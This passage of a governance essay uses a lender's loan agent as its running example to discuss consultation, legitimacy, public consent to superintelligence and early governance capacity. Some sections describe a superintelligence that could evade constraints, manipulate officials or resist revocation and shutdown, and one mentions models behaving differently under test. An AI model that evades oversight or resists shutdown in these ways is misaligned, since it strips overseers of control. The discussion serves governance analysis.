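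Consultation like Amsterdam's appears to be the norm. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* and found that most asked people for their views without giving them a share in the main decisions. None of this proves that sharing power leads to better designs, because organisations willing to share it may also be more willing to change. But it suggests that the lender should say beforehand which decisions are still open. If it has already signed the contract for its agent, it can still consult borrowers about spending limits and letters, but it shouldn't pretend that the purchase is still undecided.

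### Notice, appeals and workers

Much of the routine works for the agent without changes. The agent still handles 2,000 applications a day, and if it refuses 800 of them, as the scoring model's process might, the likely number of appeals hardly changes. If 2% of refused applicants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, one person can hear all 16 in a working day.

US lenders already have to notify applicants they refuse, normally within 30 days, and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. European data protection law lets people demand that a person intervene in some fully automated decisions. The lender should also state in its notice that an AI agent handled the application and explain how to reach someone who can reverse the agent's decision. That person needs the original payslips as well as the agent's notes.

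Appeals could still become unmanageable if applicants get agents of their own. If those agents automatically appealed for all 800 refused applicants, the hearings would take 400 hours a day, or the work of 50 people. The lender could require each appeal to identify a disputed fact, such as a wrong income figure, and correct the simple errors first.

Consulting workers also remains useful. Loan officers know which payslips are hard to read, and they will have to take over if the agent fails. They may also lose their jobs to it, an effect that the impact assessment should cover. Their warnings can still be accurate, though managers may be tempted to dismiss them as self-interested. German law goes beyond consultation by requiring an employer to get the agreement of its works council, the employees' elected body, before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

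### A developer that never meets the applicants

The developer of the model behind the agent may serve thousands of firms in lending, medicine, education and other fields. It cannot list everyone its model affects, and a refused applicant may never learn the developer's name.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that the operators of an AI system cannot fully understand how it behaves in the world without hearing from the people who have dealt with it. It proposes collecting individual reports and looking for patterns across them. Suppose the model misreads one kind of payslip, affecting one application in 10,000. The lender, with 60,000 applications a month, would have about six cases a month. If 5% of those applicants complained, it would receive one complaint about every three months, too few for anyone to see a pattern. If a hundred similar lenders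 pooled their complaints, they would have about 30 a month.

This redesign is practical because the lender's contract could require the supplier to pass complaints to the developer and report back on what it fixed. But pooled reports will miss people who don't know anything went wrong. An applicant whose income the agent overstated will probably be pleased with the loan until the repayments start. Reports also arrive after the harm, so developers still need some way to consult people in advance about a model's general behaviour.

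### Asking the public how a model should behave

Anthropic made an early attempt to involve the public in 2023, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that helps find statements supported across opposing groups. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ideas into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. Roughly half of it overlapped with the company's own list. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic had built that model for research, but in 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude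 3 models.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared public preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

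The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's rules.

Researchers and AI models used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. There was a good argument for not simply following the participants, because they judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule would help someone run mass political persuasion. But OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide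 enough legitimacy. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which override the rules below them.

Later work has reached more people without giving them more power. In 2026, Anthropic published the results of interviews that Claude had conducted with about 81,000 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI. Only Claude users were eligible, which could exclude people affected by Claude, such as someone refused a loan by an agent built on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes exercises like collective alignment as a way to keep humanity in control of AI's behaviour, but participants who can only advise do not control that behaviour.

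### Legitimacy and reasons people can follow

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens could endorse its basic terms, so citizens must be able to follow the reasons for them. Someone who needs credit and cannot avoid a lender's decision has a similar claim to an explanation if refused, even though a loan refusal is not a law.

The method behind COMPAS, a sentencing tool used in American courts, is secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the tool, but required written warnings and barred them from letting the score determine a sentence. Rost distinguishes "opacity", such as this secrecy, from "incomprehensibility", where people could inspect everything a system did and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible because its advantage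 would come from thinking that people cannot do.

That does not quite follow, because a reason can be easier to check than to find. The lender's last system might find a sign of unreliability that an officer could confirm in the bank statements. Legitimacy is threatened only where people can neither find the reasons nor check them. How often that would happen is unknown, and Rost accepts that the classification would change if the problem were only opacity.

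Making better decisions would not by itself give anyone the right to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund calls it an "expert/boss fallacy" to think that someone who knows best is therefore entitled to command. A doctor may know which diet would suit a patient, but she has no right to order him to follow it.

### Non-domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time and nobody could stop him. Even a well-behaved AI system would therefore fail Pettit's test if the people subject to it could not challenge or overrule it.

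Even weak AI systems can subject people to domination. Defendants could not inspect COMPAS or contest its inputs, and ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. Rost thinks a structured right to contest the score would address this domination, and this remedy requires no new theory.

Borrowers are also protected by being able to apply to another lender. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses a reliable applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is about 0.03% (0.2^5). If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each of them, the chance is 20%. The model's developer would then have a great deal of power over who can borrow, even if it never sought that power. Regulators can limit this power, for instance by requiring lenders to use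 different models or offer a separate human review.

Regulators could lose the ability to make an AI system obey if the capability gap became large enough. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might evade its constraints or manipulate the officials who enforce them. People would also find it hard to tell which of its decisions to contest, and this loss of understanding would damage both legitimacy and non-domination.

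### Track records, revocation and limits

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directions do better at what they already have reason to do. On this view, an authority can be legitimate even if people can't understand its reasoning, as long as they can understand its track record. The lender could show that borrowers chosen by its last system repay more often and fall into hardship less often.

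But someone has to choose the measures. Repayment shows whether the lender made money, not whether borrowers skipped meals to pay. Rost notes that a superintelligent system might understand how measures relate to values better than any of its overseers, who would then need its help to judge it. This is a serious worry for a system with broad effects on an economy, but less so for a loan, because borrowers know whether they could pay the rent.

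Another reply is to keep the power revocable. Some political theorists compare the state to a trustee, who can act for people without their specific consent as long as he serves their interests and they can remove him. Rost's example is Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC for a term of at most six months. He won the war within sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that such arrangements worked because a dictator's advantage was limited and other Romans could enforce his return to private life. Revoking the authority of a far more capable system runs into the same difficulties as shutting it down.

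Organisations can also limit what the system decides. Rost identifies several ways such limits erode: legislators hand over more because the first results were good, a crisis leads people to approve an intervention after it has happened, and the boundaries between subjects are vague. The lender's limits could easily erode too. An agent that does well at arranging repayment dates might take over overdue debts, then interest rates, with a manager approving each step but nobody approving the overall expansion. The lender should list in advance the powers it will not extend without consulting borrowers again.

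*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible stricter limit, a social taboo against AGI affecting people without their prior consent. The AGI could still suggest actions for a responsible person to approve. This would protect people well if they could refuse without penalty, but an applicant who must accept the system to get any loan has little choice.

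These replies work best together, and for a system with a narrow task, results that people can judge and a working off switch. If the lender's last system only estimates default risk, all three conditions can hold. If it fully controls lending, its power to refuse people for reasons nobody can assess requires a new concept of legitimate authority, which no amount of consultation would supply.

### Consent to superintelligence

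Consultation usually begins after someone has decided to build a system. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) objects that research on aligning AGI with human values assumes an answer to the earlier question of whether anyone should build it. The paper places the burden on developers to show that the risks are manageable, though it does not conclude that governments should forbid AGI.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Rost reports more than 133,000 signatories by April 2026. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, argues that unless superintelligence comes from a global consensus, everyone will share the risks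 but not the benefits.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that in a poll of Americans the institute also commissioned, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that figure, because the 95% includes everyone who was undecided or wanted only some regulation. The 64% is better evidence that the public has not consented, though the poll covered only one country.

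Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive, as thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball doubted that safety research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe, and he feared the global body that would have to enforce the ban. Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to implement. He has a point, since an inspector can recognise a child in a factory more easily than a training run that will produce superintelligence.

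Supporters of a ban have since filled in some of the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. According to the paper, the treaty would forgo some useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian control, though fewer such openings than the present course does. On 8 September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

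"Public buy-in" remains the vaguer of the statement's two conditions. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person block the technology forever, while requiring only 64% of the world's people to agree could expose almost three billion others to a risk they had not accepted. A refusal also affects people who did not choose it, including patients who might have benefited from a faster cure. Democracies regularly face such disagreements, but they can usually reverse a decision at the next election. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* treats the power to withdraw consent as part of democratic legitimacy, and a public that approved an uncontrollable system could not withdraw its consent. That is a good reason to demand stronger agreement for superintelligence than for an ordinary law, and to settle how people could stop the system before they are asked to approve it.

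### The employees' letter

The people building these systems are also stakeholders, and they have better information than almost anyone else. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

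*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) includes the letter's full text and much of the reaction. Signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It had 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. An early tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers estimated that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories were a small minority of staff, though an unusually senior one. On the first day, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have feared for their careers, while others may have wanted privacy.

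Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the workers turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may just lose its place to a less careful rival. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios quotes Sam Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt.

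The employers' support means less than it appears to, because the request required nothing of them immediately. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees had earlier made a more awkward demand, urging the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the July letter understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. But the milder wording attracted people who would not have signed a call for a ban, including Ball.

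Employees cannot represent the public, because many own shares in their companies and might profit from rules that slowed every competitor equally. Their knowledge is most useful in a developer's routine work. Before each major internal deployment, the developer could ask its staff for objections and respond to those objections in writing.

### AI systems as stakeholders

Some philosophers think AI systems themselves may eventually have to count as stakeholders. If a system could suffer or have its life go well, its interests would matter for the same reason that an animal's do, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that people who build generally intelligent systems take on responsibilities towards them. Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that any AI system feels anything, and that a model trained on human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had them. Developers also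 shape what a model says it wants, so a company that gave its models a vote could use copies of them to outvote the loan applicants. People also disagree about whether such systems should be built. In the survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 44% of the public and 27% of AI researchers agreed that developers should actively avoid building systems with subjective experience. In late 2025 Anthropic committed to interviewing its models about their preferences before retiring them. Because it did not promise to act on the answers, the commitment wastes little effort if the sceptics are right.

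## Whether building governance capacity early helps

Most of the lender's routines need to be redesigned for its agent, and nearly all of them partly fail for a system with full control of lending. A manager could fairly ask why the lender should pay for these routines now, when it will have to rebuild them within a few years and nobody knows how to rebuild some of them.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

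Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2023), who helped develop the hourglass model, divide AI governance into two problems in *Discerning Between the "easy" and "Hard" Problems of AI Governance*. The "easy" problem is how an organisation keeps its design, development and use of AI in line with laws, values and norms. The "hard" problem is that AI is a general-purpose technology that transforms organisations and societies. They do not expect anyone to solve the hard problem once and for all. People have to keep making sense of the changes, and a partial solution may create unforeseen difficulties.

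Their case for working on the easy problem has three premises:

- Organisations can solve the easy problem, at least provisionally, by governing their data, algorithms and systems.
- Doing so reduces bias, harm and secrecy, which is worthwhile whatever happens later.
- Responsible practices in organisations create virtuous cycles instead of vicious ones, and so help with the hard problem too.

The lender's scoring model supports the first two claims. Staff can compare approval rates between groups, find an unfair gap and correct it. The claim about virtuous cycles needs more support. A cycle might start when the lender gives refused applicants specific reasons. Some applicants point out errors, the lender fixes them, and later applicants see that complaining is worth the trouble. But good conduct by each organisation does not always produce a good result for society. For example, lenders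 that share a model can all obey the law and still all refuse the same reliable borrower.

Superintelligence is also a different problem from the one that Minkkinen and Mäntymäki call hard. A country in which every bank, employer and insurer relied on simple scoring models would face their hard problem in full. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to AGI or superintelligence has to defend some further premises:

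- Some of what organisations build for narrow AI still works for far more capable systems.
- Adapting it is quicker or cheaper than starting from nothing.
- The early version does not mislead people or get in the way of a better one.
- Organisations can adapt it about as fast as the systems change.

Even if all of these claims are false, the lender should still govern its scoring model, because the model affects real applicants today. The extended argument is needed only to justify spending beyond that.

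### What the early work leaves behind

Starting governance early could leave an organisation with trained staff, an inventory of its AI systems, incident data, settled lines of authority and practice in stopping systems. The table shows which of these the lender would still have under each verdict.

| Early work | Routine carries over | Routine carries over after redesign | Routine needs a new concept |
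|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | They keep doing the same job | They know the business, but need training in permissions and sampling | They can judge visible results, but not the system's reasons |
| Inventory | Staff add new entries | Identifiers and owners stay; staff add tools, permissions and memory | It lists what the system can reach, but gives no evidence that its decisions are fair |
| Incident data | Old fault rates remain a guide | Old fault rates expire; records of how slowly people responded stay useful | It says little about faults that nobody can recognise |
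| Settled authority | The same people decide | Owners need new powers and contracts | Owners can refuse to hand over control, but cannot justify the system's decisions |
| Practice in stopping systems | The same drill works | Staff practise with accounts, pauses and manual work | It helps only while the system cannot get around the stop |

Incident data loses more of its value than one might expect, because a fault rate describes a particular system. Five years of figures on the scoring model would be a poor guide to the agent's faults. But the same log also records how the lender's staff respond to faults, which changes more slowly. If they took nine days on average to notice a fault in the scoring model, the lender has good reason to install automatic pauses before it gives the agent access to money.

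Of the governance capacity an organisation builds early, settled authority stays useful longest. Most of the lender's routines would still work if its last system only estimated default risk. Somebody therefore has to insist on that smaller role, probably against colleagues who have already counted the savings from giving the system full control. Someone is more likely to do so in an organisation that has spent years settling who may refuse a deployment.

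Building governance capacity early has a real but limited benefit. It can help people turn down a use of AI that they cannot govern, but it helps much less once they have handed over control. There is also little reason to think that a lender's compliance staff would discover how to make a superintelligent system accept shutdown.

### Singapore in 2020 and 2026

Singapore is a useful test case because its government wrote AI guidance for companies before today's agents existed and later extended it to cover them. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from the country's data protection commission (PDPC), is voluntary and covers four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with stakeholders. The minister's foreword cited GPT-2, an early text generator, as an example of how far AI had come.

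Under the part on human involvement, companies should estimate how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. They then choose whether a person approves each decision (in the loop), supervises and can take over (over the loop), or does neither (out of the loop). The ride-hailing company Grab left people out of the loop when matching drivers to passengers. It made more than 5,000 matches a minute, and a poor match did little harm.

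Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the new framework builds on the 2020 one. On 20 May, IMDA, the government's infocomm and media regulator, released version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies.

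| Subject | 2020 | January 2026 | Added in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checks | In, over or out of the loop, depending on likely harm | Checkpoints where a person must approve | Tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take |
| Limits | A way to shut down safety-critical systems when people cannot take control | Limits on an agent's autonomy, tools and data | Advice on choosing between limits built into a system and instructions in a prompt |
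| Responsibility | Clear roles, with a department that owns each model | People remain accountable for agents | Separate roles for companies that supply platforms and those that build agents on them |
| Changes | Regular reviews and tuning | Controls throughout an agent's life | Procedures to stop small changes having large effects |
| Staff | Training to interpret outputs and detect bias | Training for people who use agents | Keeping the skills to work without agents |

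The additions address real gaps. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the worry behind the last row: if agents take over entry-level tasks, employees may no longer know how to do critical work by hand when an agent fails. IMDA also recommends denying agents permission by default when no human approver is available. Other changes are more doubtful. IMDA lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, which could leave the lender without the named owner its accountability map needs. The fourth area now covers the responsibilities of people who use agents. If an agent refuses an applicant without ever talking to her, she fits better under the 2020 heading, which covered stakeholders in general.

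It is harder to tell whether companies reused their earlier work or the government only reused its vocabulary. One case study in version 1.5 comes from Dayos, a software company that replaced its internal IT help system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests alone. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

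All three of Dayos's questions appear in the 2020 framework, two of them in a footnote. But a careful company might think of them anyway, and nothing in the case study suggests that Dayos took them from the framework. The overlap looks like continuity of ideas.

Two other companies offer better evidence of reuse. The drug maker MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy and sends the middle levels through an AI impact assessment that it already had. That assessment was too weak for the highest levels, so MSD is installing new software for them that enforces rules while an agent runs. PwC Singapore handles updates to the models behind its report-drafting agents through the standard change-management process it had before it adopted the agents.

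The case studies support the claim that some early work survives, but they don't yet show that it saves time or prevents harm. The companies supplied them for a guide to good practice, so they had little reason to report failures. None of the studies compares a company that had governed narrow AI with one that started from nothing. A better test would be to give both kinds of company similar agents, then measure how long each took to set up working controls and how many planted faults its staff caught.

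### Skill in the old routine

Experience can also be a handicap. In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March describe a "competency trap". An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It never gets enough practice with a superior procedure to make switching worthwhile.

Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 60% of planted errors by checking the agent's actions one at a time. If they instead read whole applications, they would catch only 50% in the first month but 80% after six months of practice. A manager who compared the two methods after a month would keep checking individual actions based on the figures so far, even though reading whole applications would eventually catch more errors.

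Governments face a similar problem. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, argues that new AI institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices can constrain or catalyse later governance. When something unexpected happens, governments often rely on existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than developing new ones. This makes a badly designed institution more harmful, but it is also a reason to have a decent one in place beforehand.

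Both arguments are better objections to building rigid routines than to building early. The lender can write down what each routine assumes and set a date when the routine lapses unless someone shows that the assumptions still hold. It can also let reviewers practise a new method for six months before comparing it with the old one. IMDA revised its framework after four months, so a document can be revised quickly, but retraining a team of reviewers is harder.

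### Governance on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a more cynical account of formal structure in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect in order to look legitimate, then keep those structures apart from the work itself. An AI ethics committee could satisfy investors and regulators without changing a decision. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, few holders of the top AI governance role could veto a system, which suggests that this happens.

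The lender can look for this separation in its own records. If its AI committee considered 40 proposals last year and approved all 40 unchanged, the committee may be a formality, or the proposals may have been good. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent, but a low rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers should rarely overrule a reliable agent. Planting a few bad proposals, like planting bad applications, would help show whether reviewers catch problems.

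Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined how governance paperwork can fail to give organisations control over their AI systems. They stress-tested NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a consumer lending setting. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles: a senior executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager, and the owner of the AI system. Each role applied the framework to two systems, a conventional model that estimates lending risk and a language-model assistant that helps underwriters assess applications.

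The three difficult cases were a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the system. A language model scored all 120 responses, five for each combination.

The scores separate governance activity, governance value and risk reduction, which organisations easily confuse. At the lender, a weekly chart of refusals would be governance activity. The chart would have governance value if it led the head of lending operations to withdraw one of the agent's permissions. It would reduce risk only if fewer applicants were then wrongly refused.

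The simulated staff were generally good at turning the framework into activities suited to their roles. They had more trouble producing governance value, which depended strongly on the role and on whether a warning reached someone with the authority to act. Simons and Broniatowski scored governance value by its weakest component, so a response with clear duties but no route to a decision-maker scored badly. The framework fitted the conventional model better than it fitted the assistant, whose risks came partly from how underwriters used it. Responses showed plausible risk reduction only when they had governance value and the framework fully fitted the system, and not all responses that met both conditions showed it.

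No real organisation took part, and Simons and Broniatowski did not set out to predict how one would behave. A language model may write a more orderly account of its duties than a tired manager would, and a second language model may rate such prose highly. The result is best read as a list of places where a real organisation should look for problems. It is still bad news for the lender, because the lender's agent acts on its own and probably fits the framework less well than an assistant that only advises.

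Paperwork can also do damage by making managers confident. IMDA hopes that companies that manage the risks properly will adopt agents "with greater confidence". Suppose new controls halve the rate of harmful actions by the lender's agent, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Encouraged, the lender triples the agent's work from 20,000 actions a day to 60,000. Harmful actions then rise from 20 a day to 30, even though the controls work as promised. The lender should therefore limit total harm as well as the rate of harmful actions.

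### More rules and less control

Frimpong (2026) goes further in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* and suggests that more regulation may leave organisations with less control over their AI. Frimpong proposes four ways this could happen. Firms divide authority over AI governance among compliance, legal, risk, security and other departments. They add symbolic structures, such as committees that cannot veto anything. Control moves to outside suppliers while the firm remains accountable. Finally, so many people have a say that nobody can act decisively.

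Fragmentation can slow a response. If five departments must all agree before the lender stops its agent, and each has a 90% chance of replying within an hour, the lender has a 59% chance of stopping it in that hour (0.9^5). But if any one of the five may stop the agent, the chance that at least one responds in that hour is almost 100%. In this example, the decision rule matters much more than the number of departments.

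Frimpong presents the hypothesis as a theory for others to test and does not claim that inversion happens everywhere. It will be hard to test, because firms with complicated AI probably attract more regulation and have less control for other reasons. A bank that buys a proprietary model cannot see how it works, whether or not a regulator asks for an ethics policy. Some regulation, such as Britain's regime for senior managers in finance, also reduces fragmentation.

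The hypothesis is still a useful warning about building governance capacity early. Each new worry about AI can lead to another committee, and committees seldom disband. Before adding one, the lender could require the committee's sponsor to name the decision it will make and the existing body that will stop making that decision.

### An experiment with procedures for agents

Longer procedures do not always help AI agents either. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) put an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters before the tasks they gave various models. The tasks came from a set of 75 that simulate healthcare administration, such as deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance.

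The full procedure gave the less capable models no reliable benefit. On one pooled measure that gives partial credit, it lowered the score from 0.431 to 0.393. A single sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved raised the score to 0.590. Tasks completed in full also rose from two out of 20 to four, though that difference could easily be luck.

Results for frontier models were mixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed ten of 25 advance-approval tasks with the procedure and six without it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved on these tasks but did worse on reviews of whether care was appropriate. When Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished case should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards, it completed 17 of the 25. On tasks that involved managing patients' care, the general procedure led to better results than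 the case-specific description.

The experiment gave instructions to models, so it has no direct bearing on whether a bank should have a risk committee. A model has to use part of its limited capacity to follow a long prompt. An overloaded compliance officer may be in a similar position, but that analogy would need its own evidence. The lender can apply the result to its agent's instructions. It should test a short check, such as confirming that a new repayment date was saved, before it adds the whole lending manual.

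### Building a routine in 18 months

Suppose the lender needs 18 months to design a review routine, buy the software and train its staff. The systems will improve in that time. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time.

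If task length doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in the 18 months the lender takes to build its routine (2^(18/7)), and if it doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold (2^(18/4)). METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would give about 70-fold growth, though METR later revised some recent horizons downwards.

If the records got longer in proportion to this growth, a case that took reviewers ten minutes at the start would take an hour after a sixfold increase and almost four hours after a 23-fold increase. A routine based on reading whole cases could therefore be out of date by the time it was introduced. The growth would affect a payment limit much less, because the payment system blocks a transfer above $10,000 whether the agent spent five minutes or five days deciding to make it.

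The calculation may not hold for lending, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and similar work, and horizons for lending may grow at a different rate. Past doubling times may also not continue. METR's time-horizon measure does not cover how much damage a mistake would do, whether a model behaves differently under test, or whether a reviewer can follow the model's reasons. It also describes the best models available, whereas the lender's agent improves only when the lender accepts a new version. The lender can keep the old version until its routine is ready, if its contract allows this and competitors' faster agents do not pressure it to upgrade.

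A lender would do better to deliver the routine in smaller parts than to wait, because if it starts 18 months later it will still need time to train people and settle who decides. Suppose each part takes four months, about as long as IMDA's revision. By the time the lender can use a part, the length of tasks AI can complete will have doubled if it doubles every four months, or grown about 2.6-fold if it doubles every 89 days, as METR estimates. Both are much easier to plan for than the 23-fold or 70-fold growth those rates would produce over 18 months.

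### What to build first

Nobody knows whether AI progress will slow, continue at its present rate or speed up. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework that ministries, courts and other public bodies should be able to use in all three cases. The framework has six layers. The organisation monitors what AI systems can do, and sorts its uses of AI by type of risk, sector and how easily it can reverse an error. It sets conditions that trigger stricter controls, and uses several safeguards in case one fails. It plans how the work of its staff will change, and it reviews all of this on a fixed cycle.

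Xavier has not tested the framework, and presents the layers as a cycle without ranking them. Most of them are also familiar from private companies. The useful part is the standard for choosing: prefer measures that would be worth having at any of the three speeds. A lender with a limited budget should also prefer measures whose cost does not rise as the agent's tasks get longer. On those two grounds it might build in this order:

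1. *The power to stop a system, and a way to work without it.* The lender authorises duty staff to stop any system, keeps the controls out of the system's reach and holds regular drills. If progress is slow, this still protects it from ordinary software faults. If progress is fast, it gives people time to think. OpenAI's slow response to its agents in 2026 showed that technical skill is no substitute for this practice.
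2. *A list of permissions, and records that the agent cannot edit.* These show what each system can reach and what it has done. The lender needs both to investigate a fault in any system, and can collect much of the information from its payment and mail systems.
3. *Triggers with a named measurement.* For instance, if reviewers miss more than a fifth of planted errors, the agent loses permission to refuse loans until they improve. The lender should decide now who will take the measurement, and require the board's approval to loosen a trigger, since Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause when the competition made it inconvenient.
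4. *A team that can review whole cases.* This is expensive and may need frequent redesign, so the lender should start with a few people and expand the team if planted errors show that it works.

Xavier suggests reviewing the arrangements quarterly or every six months. The choice matters if progress is fast. When task length doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews and 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones. The lender could start with quarterly reviews and hold them less often if successive reviews find little to change.

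The lender can delay writing detailed manuals on how a particular agent behaves. A new model may make a manual wrong before staff have learned it, and if progress slows, the lender will have plenty of time to write one.
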